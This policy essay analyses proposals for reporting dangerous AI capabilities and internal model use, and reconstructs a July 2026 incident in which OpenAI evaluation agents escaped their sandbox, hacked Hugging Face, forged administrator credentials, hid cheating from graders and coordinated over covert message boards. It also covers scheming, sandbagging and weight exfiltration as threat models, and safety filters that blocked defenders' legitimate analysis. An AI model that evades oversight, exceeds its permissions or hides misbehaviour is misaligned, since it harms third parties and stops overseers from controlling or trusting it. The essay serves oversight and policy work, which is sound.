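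To protect trade secrets, the authors would leave model architecture, training data and training methods out of reports, and exempt any remaining secrets from freedom-of-information requests. This is a good solution for the most valuable information, but their suggested form still calls for the number and type of chips and the location of the computing equipment, which competitors and thieves would also like to know.

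O'Brien and his coauthors have less to offer on definitions. A company unsure what counts as reportable might report everything to avoid liability, or hold back for fear that legal protections won't cover its report. They acknowledge this problem but leave it to the standards process. They note that even the word "high" could mean ten expected deaths to one reader and a thousand to another. A duty to report would be hard to enforce until someone defines the terms.

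Vague terms would also increase the number of reports, and the authors cite the difficulties of the American tip line for child sexual abuse material. They expect most reports to come from 5 to 10 companies that test their models about four times a year. If each company reported on all six of the paper's risk areas each time, the office would get 120 to 240 reports a year, well within its planned capacity. Independent researchers could add many more reports of lower quality, so the authors suggest using electronic signatures to move reports from trusted finders to the front of the queue.

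Several interviewees had the opposite worry, that an office looking for sudden jumps would miss a danger that grows in small steps. The authors agreed that closer, continuous monitoring would eventually be necessary. It would need more staff and bring back the problem of volume.

After what happened in 2025, the most damaging objection to the plan is that it depends on one government. The authors concentrated on the United States because most developers of advanced AI were there, and left systems for China and Britain to later research. If the US government did not act, they thought a private coordinator could start without new legislation and might hire more easily, but they preferred a public one because the information bears on national security. They were right to call for a law, since it would have been harder to undo than an executive order, which the next president could revoke.

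### Other proposals for early warning

Pistillo and Stix, who work at the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, cite CDDC and adopt its idea of a clearinghouse. They would have national AI safety institutes run it, partly because most of these institutes cannot punish the companies that report to them. They also want developers to report much earlier, when a model shows precursory capabilities, which are simpler abilities that a model needs before it can have the dangerous one. Their worked example is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its makers did not intend. For instance, a model cannot reason about undermining human oversight unless it can reason that people have power over it. The institutes would protect reports more strictly as the reported abilities came closer to the dangerous one, and would warn one another.

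This approach handles gradual progress and dependence on Washington better than CDDC does. But it would produce more reports that mean less, because many early steps, such as being able to achieve goals, are abilities that any useful model must have. Developers would also have to agree on the steps in advance. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, should lead them towards a preliminary consensus.

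A 2025 proposal with 34 authors is closer to ordinary software practice. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise its plan for a Disclosure Coordination Center that would receive standard reports of flaws in AI systems. Flaws often recur in similar systems, so the center would alert every affected company and, after a delay, the public. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith. The comparison with software vulnerabilities works better here, because a developer can often correct a flaw. But the proposal covers harms as varied as bad mental health advice and fake intimate images, whereas O'Brien and his co-authors kept CDDC narrow because they feared that a team handling reports on every AI risk would be too slow to spot an extreme one. Longpre and Appel's summary does not mention CDDC.

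Hersman responded to the events of June 2026 by proposing an AI threat fusion center. She once directed the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency and now works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where O'Brien held a fellowship. CDDC mainly passes information from finders to the government. Hersman's center would also pass classified information from the government to companies, so that they could design safeguards around what intelligence agencies know about people seeking dangerous weapons. Firewalls would stop regulators and police from using what companies share to punish those companies. She credits IAPS's later national security playbook with proposing a federal "fusion point" for information about AI risks, and her article does not name CDDC.

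Hersman wants the center to start with biology, where she expects the next crisis and finds no established channel between government and industry. The other scenario in the CDDC paper suggests why that crisis would be harder to manage than Mythos. In it, academic researchers discover that a biological design tool is getting steadily better at producing viable viruses, and forecasts suggest that many more developers could build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months. Defenders have no software to patch, so they restrict who may use the tool, improve the screening of DNA orders and begin work on vaccines. The paper does not say whether they finish in time.

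## Models inside AI companies and the July 2026 incident

Deployment corrections apply to models that customers already use, but a developer's own staff often work with a model for weeks or months before any customer does. O'Brien's joint work on access to powerful models first dealt with outside users. In *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), he and other IAPS researchers set out three approaches to differential access. A developer can encourage wide use of a cyber capability (Promote Access), control who gets it (Manage Access) or withhold it from almost everyone (Deny by Default). They argued that developers should aim to give defenders an advantage even in the most restrictive case.

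This does not cover what happens inside the company, where staff already have the model. Oscar Delaney, Sambhav Maheshwari, O'Brien, Theo Bearman and Oliver Guest addressed that in April 2026 in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide to the reports developers should send to regulators.

### What the guide asks for

Internal use is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before release or with fewer safeguards than the public version. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons why it can be riskier than public use. Internal models can often reach training systems, security controls and model weights. Few outsiders examine them. Some staff use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters. Delaney and colleagues also expect the capability gap between internal and public models to grow, because a company whose model speeds up AI research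 has a reason to keep it from competitors.

They concentrate on two threats. The first is that a model might act on its own, for example by hiding its abilities during a test, sabotaging the training of its successor or copying its own weights out of the company. The second is that a rogue insider might misuse, steal or tamper with a model, perhaps for a foreign government. For each threat, the developer makes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument covers means, motive and opportunity.

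For a model acting on its own, evidence about means includes tests of its skill at hacking, persuasion and AI research, and of whether it can tell a test from real use. Evidence about motive includes "honeypot" tests, which give the model what looks like an unwatched chance to misbehave, and a log of misbehaviour staff have seen. The authors want the bar for logging to be deliberately low. To show opportunity, the developer describes what the model can reach, how much of its code goes into use without human review, and how often monitors catch known bad behaviour.

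Delaney and colleagues expect arguments from lack of means to weaken first, because models keep getting more capable. A low test score can also mislead, since a model may underperform on purpose or gain abilities later from new tools. Arguments from lack of opportunity hold up better if the company regularly attacks its own controls, but a model that is better than people at hacking may find holes that its testers missed. They therefore expect motive to matter most in the long run. However, models sometimes fake good behaviour, so evidence about motive may be the least reliable of the three.

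A safety case has to show only that internal use of a model adds no meaningful risk beyond that of AI systems the public can already use, not that the model is harmless. This standard directs attention to what is new about the internal model, but it loosens as public models become more dangerous.

### When a report is due

The guide uses three questions to decide when a developer must report:

1. Is the system riskier than anything the developer has released? It might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or have been through a new kind of training that makes its aims harder to check. If it is no riskier, the developer owes only whatever the law already requires.
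2. Has something undermined the previous safety case? A rise in means, motive or opportunity counts, as does a serious and unforeseen incident. If there is no safety case yet, the answer is yes. The developer then has 14 days to submit a full safety case, or a narrower update if only part of the old one has failed.
3. Have three months passed since the last report? If so, the developer sends a quarterly report even if little has changed, because many small changes can add up to a large one.

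If the 14 days had run from the start of Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview, a report would have been due by 10 March 2026, four weeks before the public announcement. That notice would have been useful, though a model can do a lot of harm in 14 days.

Material about insiders goes to the regulator in a separate confidential annex. It covers how the company vets staff, who can reach the weights and how the company watches for theft, information that would help a dishonest employee. Delaney and colleagues consider the material on misbehaving models more suitable for a public summary. The annex is a sensible precaution, but it prevents the outside testers proposed in the ASPIRE framework from checking this half of the report. That leaves the job to regulators, and Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that the reports' usefulness is limited by regulators' ability to assess them.

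### What the law requires and what the guide adds

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have nearly identical text on internal use. Developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must review their safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company, and report on internal risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Neither law sets a minimum standard for the safeguards, but companies must follow their own frameworks. Illinois's SB 315 also requires regular summaries of internal-use risks (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026) and adds a mandatory independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

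The European Union's AI Act does not specify whether it covers internal use. Developers that sign the accompanying Code of Practice agree to describe how they use a model, including to build or check other models. They also agree to protect against insider threats and against models that copy themselves out of the developer's systems or commit sabotage.

The quarterly schedule therefore comes from the state laws. Delaney and colleagues added the 14-day deadline, the division into means, motive and opportunity, and the separate annex. They also want developers to present the strongest counterarguments to their own conclusions and to explain any evidence they leave out. Companies such as Anthropic already publish much of the information they are asked for about misbehaving models, but the guide's requests about insiders go beyond current practice.

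### The incident, date by date

ExploitGym was the hacking evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but the models were still supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI (2026) later said the model chiefly responsible for the break-in was a research prototype it had never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, played a smaller part.

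- **8–9 July:** The models escaped. Covino and colleagues put this at around 9 July, while OpenAI's later technical report dates the first internet access to 8 July.
- **11–13 July:** Looking for answers to the test, the models broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that it had detected and contained an attack by an autonomous AI system. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company had told law enforcement and did not know which model was responsible.
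- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its own data.
- **19 July:** A security alert led OpenAI to discover that its models had misbehaved. The IAPS memo, written earlier, gives 18 or 19 July.
- **20 July:** The two companies compared stolen credentials and realised that they were probably investigating the same attack.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

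The evidence about motive is mixed. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, quoted in Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), pointed out that the agents had only simulated their destructive cloud commands. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that refused to join in, one of them because the hacking was "clearly unethical". Another agent had doubts about running unauthorised code but went ahead when a second agent posted "GO" on their shared message board. A honeypot test on a single agent could easily miss this kind of influence between agents.

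OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. But OpenAI asked for a review of only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of the warnings before those dates and the response afterwards.

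### The IAPS memo

Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien wrote their memo before OpenAI published its technical report. They noted that no federal rule required companies to report on internal models or on incidents involving them. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, by Rosen and O'Brien, describes the voluntary process that Executive Order 14409 set up for developers to work with the government on the security of advanced models. The memo recommends clarifying that this process applies as soon as a company starts using a model internally. It also recommends a common standard for internal risk reports that includes the April guide's three factors, and standard rules on what incident reports contain, who receives them and when.

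To help detect attacks by AI agents, Covino and colleagues propose a common format for alerts, lasting identifiers for agents that deal with critical infrastructure, and an exchange through which model and cloud companies would find and disrupt hostile agents. The exchange seems most relevant to this case, since an agent using stolen credentials is unlikely to identify itself. They also want the government to require safety cases for high-stakes deployment and to give defenders better access to advanced models.

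*Priorities for Frontier AI Policy*, a later memo on IAPS's list of O'Brien's work, calls for governing the most powerful systems "across their full lifecycle", whereas the 2023 plan's coverage started at release.

The July memo also lists questions for Congress to ask, six about the incident and five about the whole industry. OpenAI has since answered several of those about the incident. It discovered the breach after Hugging Face did. Its safeguards failed partly because the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on this evaluation. OpenAI estimates that if they had been running, they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI has been less clear about what rules it had for telling its leadership and the government, and whether staff followed them.

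OpenAI's answers about one incident can't establish how often models across the industry exceed their permissions or how often companies tell anyone. But there had been at least one other case. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that a day before its announcement, OpenAI had described pausing another unreleased model, which had escaped a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

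### Did any law require a report?

Covino and colleagues say the incident likely fell below the reporting thresholds in California, New York and Illinois. Only California's law was in force at the time. Illinois's takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Digital Policy Alert, *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act SB0315*), as does New York's (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*).

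California's law largely supports their claim. It requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists in its analysis of the bill. Two of them require death or bodily injury, one from interference with a model's weights and the other from loss of control of a model. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* gives the threshold for that as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Neither company has disclosed harm near that scale.

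The fourth kind doesn't require an injury, and the memo doesn't discuss it. The wording in California Compute's *SB53 APCP analysis September 2025* (2025) covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. The behaviour must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and show a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents forged administrator credentials on its internal systems, and models sometimes tried to hide cheating from the automated graders. A regulator could argue that this was deception, and that ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking rather than attacks on OpenAI's own controls. OpenAI could reply that it found little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers, and that the tampering it saw never affected the logs its monitors read. The memo's "likely" is reasonable, but the case is closer than it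 suggests.

Illinois's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, so a similar incident in 2027 would raise the same question there. The deadlines differ:

| Rules | In force in July 2026? | Time to report a covered incident |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act | No | 72 hours |
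| Illinois SB 315 | No | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

OpenAI made its announcement two days after the 19 July alert, so a faster deadline would have changed little. Covino and colleagues are also right that a report need not contain much. The California provisions reproduced by CounselStack require the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the EU Code also requires signatories to supply a root cause analysis, updates every four weeks and a final report.

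It is unclear whether the EU rules applied. Anselm Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident: Reward Hacking Was Not the Whole Story*, argues that the AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. OpenAI filed an EU report about a different episode, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki to exchange messages (The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*), but that filing doesn't settle what the law requires for internal tests.

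Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre at Georgetown University, made a stronger claim than the memo. Toner (2026) wrote in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that no current policy on frontier risks would have required OpenAI to notify the public or any government body. She proposed running the usual release tests on each company's best internal models every quarter. This would complement the April guide by giving regulators regular test results to compare with the company's own argument.

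### How the 2023 plan would have fared

The 2023 plan assumed that the dangerous model was already on sale and that its developer would notice trouble first. In July, the main model was an internal prototype, and Hugging Face noticed the trouble before OpenAI did. Since the prototype had no customers for OpenAI to block or move to a fallback, many of the plan's tools were irrelevant.

Shutting down an internal model still took days, though it should have been easier than withdrawing a public one. OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In between, the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters. OpenAI reported that all work with that family of models had been shut down by 23 July, then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. The 2023 plan offers little help with this problem because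 it deals mainly with cutting off a commercial service rather than tracking down every experimental copy.

Its advice on preparation holds up better. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a makeshift message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the test didn't need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI closed off some routes and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders handling that response did not understand the significance of the message board.

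Giving incident response one clear owner, as O'Brien and colleagues had recommended, might have brought these warnings together. But the plan's way of sorting alerts could have led staff to make the same mistake on 27 June, because the company's own hacking test looks like an approved activity.

OpenAI now plans clearer rules on who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These rules resemble the preset triggers and delegated authority in the 2023 plan.

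The April guide might have helped if OpenAI had followed it and treated the May observations as a serious incident. Agents first got around the internet restrictions on 26 May, so with a fourteen-day deadline a regulator would have received a report by 9 June, a month before the escape. If the 5 July alert alone had counted as a serious incident, the report would have been due on 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

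OpenAI also didn't discover the link between the two companies' investigations until four days after Hugging Face's announcement. The 2023 plan has no procedure for a victim that doesn't know whose model attacked it. The coordinator proposed in CDDC, or the exchange proposed in the July memo, could have passed Hugging Face's evidence to every major developer at once.

### Do restrictions hurt defenders?

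The security specialist Bruce Schneier drew the opposite lesson from the incident, arguing in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that attempts to control cyber-capable models are futile. He wrote that most controls apply in one country and have little effect on models that people run on their own machines, and that any American lead is only a few months. He also argued that restrictions keep the best models from people trying to defend themselves. He wanted the US government to make clear that it would not ban models with advanced cyber capabilities.

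Hugging Face's experience supports the point about defenders. When its staff asked commercial models to analyze records of the attack, safety filters blocked much of the work. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, but Hugging Face said it was not treating this as an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

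Supporters of differential access can reply that the fault lay in who had access, not in restricting it. Even Deny by Default is meant to favour defenders, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme after the attack. A lead of a few months is also useful if defenders spend it repairing their systems. This is a good answer to the claim that restrictions must hamper defenders, but it depends on enrolling the right organisations before an attack. The July memo recommends access for federal agencies, contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, and Hugging Face might not qualify as any of these.

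The reply is less convincing for defenders who need a model on their own computers. Because Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 itself, it could keep the attack data and stolen credentials in-house, and it advised other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident. Privileged access to a model on another company's servers would not keep that data in-house, and an open model that does is equally available to attackers.
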